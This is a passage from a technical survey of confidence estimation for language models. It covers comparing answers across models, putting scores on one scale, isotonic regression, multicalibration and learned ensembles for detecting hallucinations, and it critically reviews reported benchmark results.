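Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. Of four other models, three answer "Canberra" and one answers "Sydney". If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0.2, the average similarity to the other models is (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4. AU is 0 because the model never varies, but TU is 0.6. If the model had always answered "Canberra", AU would still be 0, but TU would be only 0.2.

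Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of ten tasks. They measured similarity with sentence embeddings. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared AU from ten samples of one model with TU from two samples of each of the five. These are average AUROCs for six of the tasks:

| Task | AU | EU | TU |
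|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| German–English translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

TU had the highest average on each of these tasks, even where EU alone was close to guessing. The correlation formula helps explain this. EU equals TU minus AU, so EU and AU tend to be negatively correlated, and adding them cancels the AU term they share. EU's poor performance alone is therefore weak evidence about the value of comparing models.

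The comparison also helped detect confident errors. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had significantly higher EU than right ones. Taking more samples from the same model did not give the same improvement. In a separate test on TriviaQA, AU from 20 samples scored between 0.71 and 0.84, while TU from one sample from each of five models scored between 0.84 and 0.93.

A second signal from the same model was less useful. For Mistral 7B, a self-consistency score averaged 0.615 over eight datasets, and a score that combined self-consistency with stated confidence averaged 0.584. TU averaged 0.718. Adding self-assessment seems to have made the score worse than agreement alone, as in the example with separations of 1.5 and 0.2.

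Hamidieh and colleagues also tried weighting AU and EU unequally. The best weights differed between tasks, but on most tasks they beat the plain sum by little more than 0.01. The largest gain was 0.025, on CoQA. Equal weights therefore worked well here, and they don't require graded answers for tuning.

Some of the gain may come from checking weak answers against better ones. When Hamidieh and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with only one other model, larger and more capable partners helped more on TriviaQA, although a partner less than half Mistral's size still improved on AU. The effect is clearer in Tan and colleagues' method, which combines a probe of the answering model with a probe of a second model that has read the answer. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination with Qwen2.5 72B gave no weight to the smaller model's probe.

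Comparing a strong model with weaker ones can also make its uncertainty estimate worse. TU was worse than AU in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task. The largest drop, from 0.727 to 0.626, was for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, where it was the most accurate of the five models. When such a model disagrees with the others, it is often the one that is right.

On TriviaQA, however, TU still beat AU for answering models such as Qwen2.5 32B that were much larger than the comparison models, although both scores tended to weaken as the answering model grew. On SimpleQA, Hamidieh and colleagues found that TU raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still a weak signal, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both commercial models are well behind those of late 2026.

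Using copies of the same model with added noise for comparison gave smaller gains than using models from different families. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using models from different companies was the simplest approach the team tried and worked best. The method is less suitable for tasks with many good answers, such as summarisation, because two models can disagree and both be right.

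Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they can give the same false answer. If all five models name Rosa Parks, total uncertainty (TU) is close to zero. TU's smallest gain in the table was on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers to its questions, but shared misconceptions would also reduce the gain.

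## Putting different scores on one scale before combining them

A weighted sum works as intended only if its parts are on comparable scales. Both of BSDetector's components run from 0 to 1, but many other signals do not. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that perplexity has no upper limit, and *TruthTorchLM* (2025), which describes a software library of such scores, notes that some run from minus infinity to 0.

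Suppose that signal A runs from 0 to 1 and signal B from 0 to 40, with higher values meaning more confidence on both:

| Answer | A | B | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.9 | 12 | 6.45 |
| 2 (right) | 0.8 | 20 | 10.40 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.3 | 24 | 12.15 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.2 | 8 | 4.10 |

The average ranks the answers exactly as score B does, with a wrong answer at the top. Score A separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but has almost no effect on the ranking, because its whole range adds no more to the average than one point of B.

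### Mapping to the range 0 to 1 by formula

If a signal has known limits, a formula can rescale it to the range 0 to 1. Dividing B by 40 gives 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, and the averages with A become 0.60, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.20. Both right answers now rank above both wrong ones. This method needs no data. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale cosine similarity and semantic entropy the same way. A formula can also rescale some unbounded signals, such as perplexity, whose reciprocal always lies between 0 and 1.

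Scores with the same range can still have unequal influence when averaged. In the example, A has a standard deviation of 0.30 and the rescaled B only 0.16, so A counts for nearly twice as much. In one audit, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stated a confidence between 90 and 100. Because such scores span only a tenth of the scale, they would barely affect an average.

When a score's limits are unknown, min-max scaling takes the lowest and highest scores in a sample of answers, which need not be graded, and treats them as 0 and 1. One extreme score can then squeeze all the others into a narrow range. Quantile scaling also works on ungraded answers, and it avoids this problem by replacing each score with the share of sample answers that have lower confidence.

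### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation

This method also uses a sample of ungraded answers. It gives each signal a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In the example, B has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 6.3, so a B of 12 becomes a z-score of −0.63. Averaging the two z-scores for each answer gives 0.26, 0.73, 0.22 and −1.21 for answers 1 to 4. The order is still correct, but answer 1 scores only slightly higher than answer 3 because B now has as much influence as A.

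Giving both signals equal influence is a drawback if one is much weaker than the other. Z-scores also have no fixed range. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), can map them to values between 0 and 1, but the result is not a probability of being correct. An answer with an average score gets 0.5 whether the model is right 30% of the time or 90%.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression turns a score into an estimated chance that the answer is correct, so it needs graded answers. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance. The procedure sorts the graded answers by score, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Wherever the values fall as the score rises, it averages the neighbours, and it repeats this until no falls remain. Take eight graded answers with these values of B:

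| B | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated chance | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The right answer at 8 comes before two wrong ones, so all three get their average of 0.33. The answers at 20 and 24 get 0.50 for the same reason. (With only eight answers, the estimates of 0 and 1 at the ends are far too extreme.)

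The four original values of B become 0.33, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.33. If the same procedure turns the values of A into 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the averages of A and B are 0.57, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.27.

Isotonic regression gives nearly the same estimate for every answer when a signal is useless, so that signal has little effect on the ranking. The same happens to a signal that runs backwards, like semantic entropy in Cherif's test, if the fitted curve can only rise. Formulas and z-scores fix neither problem. But isotonic regression also creates ties, such as the one between 20 and 24. Platt scaling, which Kang and colleagues list as another method that learns from grades, avoids ties by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve, though that curve may be the wrong shape.

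*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to put the scores of three language-model judges on the same scale as those of a panel of medical experts. The judges were stricter than the experts. The study used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate curve for each judge on each of four qualities, such as patient safety. After this adjustment, the judges agreed with each other much more closely. The gap between the best and worst diagnostic models also shrank from 29% to 13%, so differences between raw scores would have been misleading.

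### An experiment with 19 methods

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how much the choice of scale matters. They combined 19 methods: seven based on token probabilities, seven that compare several answers, two that use the model's self-assessment and three that read its internal states. They tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K. GPT-4o-mini's internal states are not public, so its ensembles could have included at most 16 methods.

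Bakman and colleagues used the scores in three forms: raw, as z-scores and after isotonic regression. They had 100 graded answers for fitting. They then tried seven ways of combining the scores:

- the maximum
- the minimum
- the plain mean
- a mean weighted by each method's PRR on the 100 answers
- a vote, which counts how many scores exceed a threshold
- a linear model fitted to the grades
- a decision tree, which sorts answers into groups by a series of cut-offs

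These are the PRRs. Voting and the decision tree appear only with isotonic scores.

| Scores and combination | Llama, trivia | GPT, trivia | Llama, mathematics | GPT, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Raw: maximum | 0.09 | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Raw: minimum | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Raw: mean | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Raw: weighted mean | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
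| Raw: linear model | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Z-scores: maximum | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Z-scores: minimum | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Z-scores: mean | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Z-scores: weighted mean | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Z-scores: linear model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Isotonic: maximum | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic: minimum | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
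| Isotonic: mean | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Isotonic: weighted mean | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Isotonic: linear model | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Isotonic: voting | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic: decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Taking the maximum of the raw scores did little better than random rejection on Llama's trivia answers and slightly worse than random on its mathematics answers. The method that produces the largest numbers determines the maximum, however poor that method is. Converting the scores to z-scores first, with no other change, raised the maximum's performance on trivia from 0.09 to 0.76.

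Scale mattered much less to the linear model, which reached 0.82 on Llama's trivia answers even with raw scores. Its fitted weights can make up for differences in scale, since a signal that runs from 0 to 40 gets a smaller weight.

Simple averages did well on trivia but not on mathematics. On trivia, the plain mean of z-scores equalled the best single method for Llama and beat it by 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini, the largest gain in the table. On mathematics, it fell below the best single method by 0.10 for Llama and 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini, and no weighted or unweighted mean beat that method. Weighting the z-scores by PRR helped on mathematics but made almost no difference on trivia, so weak methods probably lowered the plain mean's performance more on mathematics.

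The linear model with isotonic scores was the most reliable choice. It beat the best single method by 0.03 to 0.04 in three columns and tied in the fourth, so Bakman and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that it "consistently" did better. The comparison is demanding, though, because they picked the best single method using its test results, while a user would have to choose one in advance.

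The decision tree scored below 0.5 everywhere. With 100 answers and up to 19 signals, some cut-offs will separate right from wrong answers by luck. A tree also gives the same score to every answer in a group, which creates many ties.

The figure of 100 graded answers understates how much data went into these ensembles. Two of the 19 methods are themselves small trained models, one fitted to 18,000 examples and the other to 13,000, both including examples from TriviaQA and GSM8K. Bakman and colleagues repeated the experiment without them:

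| Scores and combination | Llama, trivia | GPT, trivia | Llama, mathematics | GPT, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Z-scores: mean | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Isotonic: mean | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Isotonic: linear model | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Without the trained models, the best single method scored lower in every column, so the previous best must have been a trained model each time. The mean of z-scores now beat the best remaining method by 0.06 and 0.08 on trivia without using any graded answers. On mathematics it still scored slightly lower, and no combination reached 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini. With so few graded answers and no margins of error, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in either table mean little.

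### Calibrating the final score

PRR measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether a combined score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. It may not, even if every component is calibrated. Suppose half of all answers are right and two independent signals each give an answer a 0.8 chance of being right. Each signal multiplies the odds by four, so the true odds are 16 to 1, or a chance of 0.94, but the average of the two scores is still 0.8. If the two signals duplicate each other, 0.8 is correct. Anyone who wants to read the combined score as a probability therefore has to calibrate it, preferably on graded answers not used to fit the combination.

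Isotonic regression and Platt scaling can put different scores on one scale. A simpler method, binning, divides the scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its range. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, compared binning with min-max scaling and with z-scores put through a sigmoid. They tested 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks where a program can check each part of a long answer. Binning gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but made the ranking worse. It creates ties, and it can reverse the order of scores if a higher range has a smaller share of right answers.

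Amit and colleagues report each measure with whichever rescaling works best for it. Their ECE and AUROC figures can therefore come from different versions of a score, so a user may not be able to get both results from a single version.

They did not test isotonic regression, which may avoid this trade-off. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, used a version that largely avoids ties by replacing the flat steps with sloping lines. On two older open-weight models, isotonic regression and binning both produced scores that matched answer quality better than min-max or quantile scaling did for almost every signal. Isotonic regression also kept PRR about the same as for the raw scores.

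### Multicalibration: calibration within groups of questions

A score can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every type of question. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give the example of questions about US state capitals and citations to mathematical papers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions of each type and every answer scores 0.7. If 90 of the capitals and 50 of the citations are right, overall accuracy is 70%, which matches the score. But the score is 20 points too low for capitals and 20 points too high for citations.

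Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups as well as overall. Here it would give the capitals 0.9 and the citations 0.5. Unlike ordinary rescaling, this can improve the ranking. All the scores tied before, so AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.74. The whole gain comes from separating the easier type of question from the harder one, and right and wrong citations still get the same score.

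If the groups don't overlap, the simplest approach is to calibrate each one separately. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) uses multicalibration instead because it allows overlap, as when a question is both about mathematics and at high-school level. Detommaso and colleagues form groups either by clustering similar prompts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The basic algorithm then works as follows:

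1. Round the scores to a fixed set of levels.
2. For every group and level, measure the gap between the average score and the share of right answers.
3. Find the gap that matters most, taking into account its size and the number of answers affected, and shift those scores to close it.
4. Repeat until all the remaining gaps are small.

Some combinations of group and level contain only a few graded answers, so the algorithm can fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues therefore also tested an improved version that adjusts larger sets of answers at a time and stops when the error on separate graded answers no longer falls.

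They applied these methods to a version of P(True) on four open-weight models, all now outdated. One test measured squared calibration error within 16 subject areas of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Averaging their results over the subjects gives:

| Method | Average error within subjects |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.091 |
| Ordinary calibration, binning | 0.032 |
| Ordinary calibration, S-shaped curve | 0.027 |
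| Multicalibration, basic version | 0.041 |
| Multicalibration, improved version | 0.023 |

Ordinary calibration produced most of the improvement. The basic version of multicalibration did worse than either ordinary method, as would be expected if it was fitting noise. The improved version beat the S-shaped curve in all 16 subjects, usually by a small margin. Detommaso and colleagues state that every method reduced the error in every subject, but four of the five slightly increased it in the "miscellaneous" group.

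Multicalibration therefore seems most worthwhile when there are many graded answers and accuracy differs sharply between known types of question. Its guarantee covers only prompts like those in the graded set, and Detommaso and colleagues warn that it does not hold for adversarial prompts.

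## Learning the combination from graded answers

BSDetector uses the same weights for every model, but a signal that works well on one model can be weak on another. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) found that P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.68 with GPT-4o on the same mathematics dataset. Graded answers show which signals work for a particular model and type of question, and a combination fitted to those answers is called a learned ensemble.

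The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions like those the model will face, have it answer them, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Compute every signal for every answer.
3. Use some of the answers to fit a rule that turns the signals into one score.
4. Test the rule on the remaining answers.

The last step matters because, with enough signals, some combination will separate right from wrong answers by luck. If there are few graded answers, cross-validation makes better use of them. It splits them into, say, five parts, fits the rule on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing.

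### Tuning the weights of an average

The simplest learned ensemble keeps BSDetector's form and changes only the weights. Bouchard and Chauhan define it as

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

where $s_k$ is the value of the $k$-th signal, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tune the weights in one of two ways. The first searches for the weights with the highest AUROC on the graded answers, then chooses a threshold. The second searches for the weights and the threshold together, using a measure that depends on both, such as F1. Here F1 combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that the threshold accepts:

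$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Take five graded answers and two signals:

| Answer | Agreement | Self-assessment | Score, 70:30 weights | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2 (right) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 3 (right) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
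| 5 (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With BSDetector's weights, answer 2 ranks below both wrong answers and AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. With equal weights, AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.65 accepts all the right answers and rejects both wrong ones. But any agreement weight between 0 and 0.625 also gives an AUROC of 1. Five answers are too few to show which of these weights is best, although the choice could matter on new questions.

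Joint tuning suits a system that will always use one threshold. If the threshold may change, tuning for AUROC is safer, because a score with a good F1 at one threshold can rank answers poorly in the rest of its range.

CVS Health's toolkit weights all signals equally if the user chooses the signals but neither tunes nor supplies the weights. Equal weighting can do worse than the strongest signal alone. The toolkit's tutorial, *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)*, lists the extra setup as a drawback of tuning.

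### The 2025 results

Bouchard and Chauhan tested their ensemble on six benchmarks with 1,000 questions each, using five-part cross-validation. The models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long outdated. With Gemini, the ensemble ranked first or second by AUROC on four benchmarks, so on the other two at least two single signals beat it. These are its F1 scores after joint tuning:

| Benchmark | Best single signal | Ensemble |
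|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (Google queries) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (trivia) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The ensemble beat the best single signal only on GSM8K, tied with it on two benchmarks, and lost to it on three. Bouchard and Chauhan's claim that the ensemble "typically surpasses its individual components" is true of most components but not of the best one.

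They identified the best signal from its test results, which a user could not do in advance. But that signal was always non-contradiction probability or semantic entropy, so a user who chose either one would often have done nearly as well as the ensemble without grading any answers.

F1 can also make a confidence score look better than it is. Gemini was right on about 70% of the SVAMP questions, so accepting every answer would give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82, not far below the ensemble's 0.88.

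In the conference version of the paper, Bouchard and Chauhan found that the ensemble had a higher F1 score than the best single signal in 16 of 24 cases, and a higher AUROC in slightly more.

### Logistic regression and trees

A weighted average can't give a negative weight to a signal that runs backwards, and its output isn't a probability. Logistic regression removes both limits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 s_1 + \dots + b_K s_K)}}$$

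Logistic regression chooses the coefficients $b$ that make the grades as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large coefficients to reduce overfitting. Suppose the fitted intercept $b_0$ is −3 and the coefficients are 4 for agreement and 2 for self-assessment. In the Canberra example, agreement is 0.563 and self-assessment is 0.75, so the sum is −3 + 2.25 + 1.5 = 0.75, and p, the estimated probability that the answer is correct, is 0.68.

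In both methods, a signal's influence doesn't depend on the values of the others. A decision tree can apply more complicated rules, such as using self-assessment only when agreement is above 0.8. A single tree tends to overfit, as it probably did in Bakman and colleagues' experiment. Random forests and boosting use many trees to avoid this. A random forest fits each tree to a random resample of the answers, considers a random subset of the signals at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Boosting fits trees one after another, each to the errors left by the previous ones.

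### The 2026 study

Chauhan and colleagues compared the weighted average, logistic regression, random forest and boosted trees. They tested these methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been overtaken by newer models. Two of the three authors created the original ensemble, so the study is not independent.

For short answers, they took 1,000 questions from each of five datasets and sampled ten extra answers per question. They then computed 19 signals based on agreement, token probabilities, self-assessment and mixtures of the three. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. Two people checked 400 of its grades against the datasets' correct answers. One agreed with 98.8% of the grades and the other with 96.2%, about as often as the two agreed with each other.

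They then split each dataset at random 25 times, each time fitting the rules on 70% of the answers and testing them on the other 30%. Each cell in this table gives the average AUROC of the best single signal, then that of the best ensemble. DROP contains questions that require counting or arithmetic on a supplied passage.

| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
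| BigMath | 0.857 / 0.850 | 0.824 / 0.882 | 0.839 / 0.853 | 0.846 / 0.878 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.861 / 0.902 | 0.832 / 0.898 | 0.811 / 0.819 | 0.738 / 0.778 |
| DROP | 0.699 / 0.741 | 0.687 / 0.740 | 0.715 / 0.767 | 0.647 / 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | 0.818 / 0.822 | 0.807 / 0.841 | 0.737 / 0.771 | 0.758 / 0.785 |
| SimpleQA | 0.817 / 0.832 | 0.845 / 0.863 | 0.838 / 0.874 | 0.784 / 0.782 |

The best ensemble won in 18 of 20 short-answer cases. With tests on code and long answers included, it won in 30 of 32, and the count by PRR was the same. For short answers, the average gain in AUROC was 0.031, with results from a loss of 0.007 to a gain of 0.066.

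The gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BigMath, from 0.824 to 0.882, was among the largest. The share of pairs in which a wrong answer ranked above a right one fell by a third, from 17.6% to 11.8%. The best single signal there was CoCoA, itself a fixed combination that multiplies the answer's average token probability (a geometric mean) by its embedding similarity to the samples. P(True) scored almost as well, at 0.81. If CoCoA and P(True) were independent, their best sum would score about 0.90 by the earlier formula. The ensemble came close to that, though it also had 17 other signals as inputs.

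### Choosing the winner after the test

Chauhan and colleagues note that they chose the best single signal using its test results, and conclude that the gain over a signal chosen realistically would be "at least as large". But the reported ensemble is also the best of four in each case, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing among them. They used cross-validation to set options within each ensemble method, such as tree depth, but not to choose which method to report. Both results therefore benefit from hindsight. The single signals probably benefit more, since there are 19 of them and only four ensembles, but a user who has to choose one ensemble method in advance should expect a smaller gain.

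The paper's detailed tables show how each method does if used throughout. Over the 20 short-answer cases, with AUROCs rounded to two decimal places as published, the results are:

| Method | Average AUROC | Beat the best single signal | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.802 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.806 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0.815 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Boosted trees | 0.803 | 14 | 2 | 4 |

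Picking the best single signal for each case with hindsight gives an average of 0.789. Random forest beat this by 0.026 on average and logistic regression by 0.017. With code and long answers included, logistic regression won in 25 of 32 cases, tied in five and lost in two, which is still a good result but less striking than 30 of 32.

The gain is larger when compared with using the same single signal everywhere. The best such signal was entailment probability, an NLI measure of how far the samples and the answer being scored imply each other. It averaged 0.75, about 0.05 less than logistic regression. CoCoA, a fixed combination, also averaged about 0.75, so it was no better overall than one good agreement measure.

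In one surprising case, OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average scored 0.80 while P(True) alone scored 0.86. The tuning could have given all the weight to P(True), so it should have done at least as well. A shortage of graded answers is an unlikely cause, because the weighted average's results levelled off early on this dataset. The more likely cause is the search, which tried 1,000 combinations of 19 weights and may never have come close to putting all the weight on one signal.

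### Why logistic regression failed in 2025

In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Bouchard and Chauhan report that they also tried logistic regression and found that most single signals beat it. A year later, logistic regression was one of the best methods. The footnote gives no figures or settings, so the reason for the difference isn't certain.

A lack of data probably doesn't explain the difference. Cross-validation left 800 answers for fitting, and Bakman and colleagues got good results from a linear model with only 100. The two studies may differ more in how they fitted the model. Agreement signals are strongly correlated, and without a suitable penalty, logistic regression can give two near-duplicate signals large coefficients of opposite sign, making the model less accurate on new answers. In 2026, Chauhan and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among 18 penalty settings by AUROC.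 Even so, an unpenalised model with 800 answers and about ten signals should rarely do worse than most of those signals, so the 2025 setup may also have contained a mistake.

### How many graded answers?

Chauhan and colleagues fitted each method to between 100 and 700 short answers. The weighted average often stopped improving by 100 to 200 answers. Logistic regression usually needed 200 to 300, though on OpenR1-Math it kept improving up to 400 or 500. Random forest and boosted trees needed 300 to 500, and boosted trees did poorly with small samples.

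The headline figure of 100 graded answers applies mainly to the weighted average, the simplest method, which also had the lowest mean AUROC. On OpenR1-Math with the Gemini models, its AUROC levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86, while random forest reached 0.90.

The number of graded errors is probably a better guide than the number of graded answers to whether there is enough data to set the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 93% of the HotpotQA questions, so 100 of its answers would contain about seven errors, too few to set 19 weights reliably. Right answers can also be scarce. GPT-4o mini was right on only 8% of the SimpleQA questions, so 100 of its answers would contain about eight right ones.

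Having few errors also makes the tests less precise. With 70 errors among 1,000 answers, AUROC typically has a sampling error of 0.02 or 0.03, though comparing two scores on the same answers is more precise. The paper's margins of error, usually 0.01 or 0.02, show how much the average varies between random splits of the same 1,000 questions. They don't show how much it would vary with new questions, so small gains may not be real.

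Chauhan and colleagues argue that an ensemble requires almost no extra grading, because a user needs graded answers anyway to find the best single signal. This is a good argument for users who plan to compare signals, but someone content with a standard NLI measure wouldn't otherwise need graded answers.

### Using an ensemble on different questions

Chauhan and colleagues tested whether an ensemble fitted on one dataset still works on another of the same kind, using pairs such as BigMath and OpenR1-Math or HotpotQA and SimpleQA. Across 28 tests, including some on code and long answers, the transferred ensemble beat the best single signal in 23, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of an ensemble fitted to the target dataset, and in 13 tests it was no lower.

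These figures again use the best of the four methods in each test, but they are still encouraging, especially for HotpotQA and SimpleQA, which differ greatly in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of HotpotQA questions correctly and 31% of SimpleQA questions.

Probabilities may transfer much less well than rankings, and the paper reports only AUROC, which measures ranking, for these tests. Suppose an answer's signals are no more typical of right answers than of wrong ones. A calibrated ensemble fitted to HotpotQA would give it a probability of about 0.93, the share of HotpotQA answers that are right, but on SimpleQA the correct figure would be 0.31. The ranking could stay accurate while the probabilities became badly misleading. Anyone who uses a threshold should check it on graded answers from the new source.

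Chauhan and colleagues did not test more distant transfers, such as from mathematics to factual questions or from one model to another, but they warn that these could cause much larger losses. Their results suggest that transfer between models could work poorly. On SimpleQA, the average entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.84 with GPT-4o but 0.54 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ensemble that learned to rely on this signal with GPT-4o would therefore be using a signal close to noise with Gemini. Even upgrading to a newer version of the same model could require a new set of graded answers.

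Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a different kind of detector, which learns from a model's internal states. Much of the detectors' success on one dataset came from an accidental pattern in the data, and they performed close to random on new kinds of data. An ensemble of 19 signals has fewer such patterns to learn than a detector that uses thousands of internal values, but it could still learn one.

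### Calibration

Three of the four methods are fitted to estimate the chance that an answer is right, so they should be better calibrated than raw signals. The weighted average is tuned only for ranking. The average ECE over the 20 short-answer cases shows the difference:

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.04 |
| Random forest | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees | 0.06 |

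Chauhan and colleagues found that the best ensemble for each case had an ECE of at most 0.06 in all 32 cases and the lowest ECE in 29 of them. On easy datasets, giving every answer the model's overall accuracy as its score is enough to achieve a low ECE.

SimpleQA is a better test because the models often answered its questions incorrectly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE was 0.52 for P(True), 0.42 for the weighted average, 0.08 for logistic regression and 0.05 for random forest. Exact-match rate had the lowest ECE of the raw signals, at 0.14.

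The comparison is still unequal because only the ensembles were fitted to the graded answers. Isotonic regression or Platt scaling could have calibrated the best single signal with the same answers. The study therefore shows that using grades improves calibration, but it doesn't show that combining signals improves it.

### Black-box and white-box ensembles

Chauhan and colleagues also refitted the ensembles for users without token probabilities and for users who can't afford extra samples. The white-box group contains six summaries of the token probabilities of a single answer. These are average AUROCs over the 20 short-answer cases:

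| Signals available | Best single signal | Best ensemble | Ensemble beat the best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| White-box only, one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| All 19 | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

The white-box ensemble gained little because its six signals are different summaries of the same numbers and tend to make the same mistakes. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all six signals and the ensemble scored 0.54.

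Chauhan and colleagues' description of black-box ensembles as "nearly as effective as full ensembles" holds only for the gain over the best signal in the same group, which was about 0.03 for both. The black-box ensemble's AUROC was 0.03 lower than the full ensemble's, and the black-box ensemble beat the best signal of any kind in only 10 of 20 cases. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 0.785 and the full ensemble scored 0.902, probably because P(True), the strongest signal there, needs token probabilities. A black-box ensemble is a good choice for users without token probabilities, but it is better to use them when they are available.

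The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA seem to contradict this. The black-box ensemble scored 0.857 and the full ensemble only 0.822, although the full ensemble included all the black-box signals and fitting could have given the others no weight. Overfitting may be part of the reason, since each fit had only about 49 errors to learn from and several of the extra signals were useless on this dataset. But Gemini 2.5 Pro made even fewer errors on HotpotQA, and for that model the full ensemble beat the black-box one, 0.841 to 0.786.

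The two figures also may not be comparable. The same table gives an AUROC of 0.828 for the best black-box signal and 0.818 for the best signal of any kind. This would be impossible if both came from the same answers and splits, because the second group includes the first. Some of the difference between the ensembles probably comes from a change in the data or software between runs, so the result is poor evidence that leaving out token probabilities helps.

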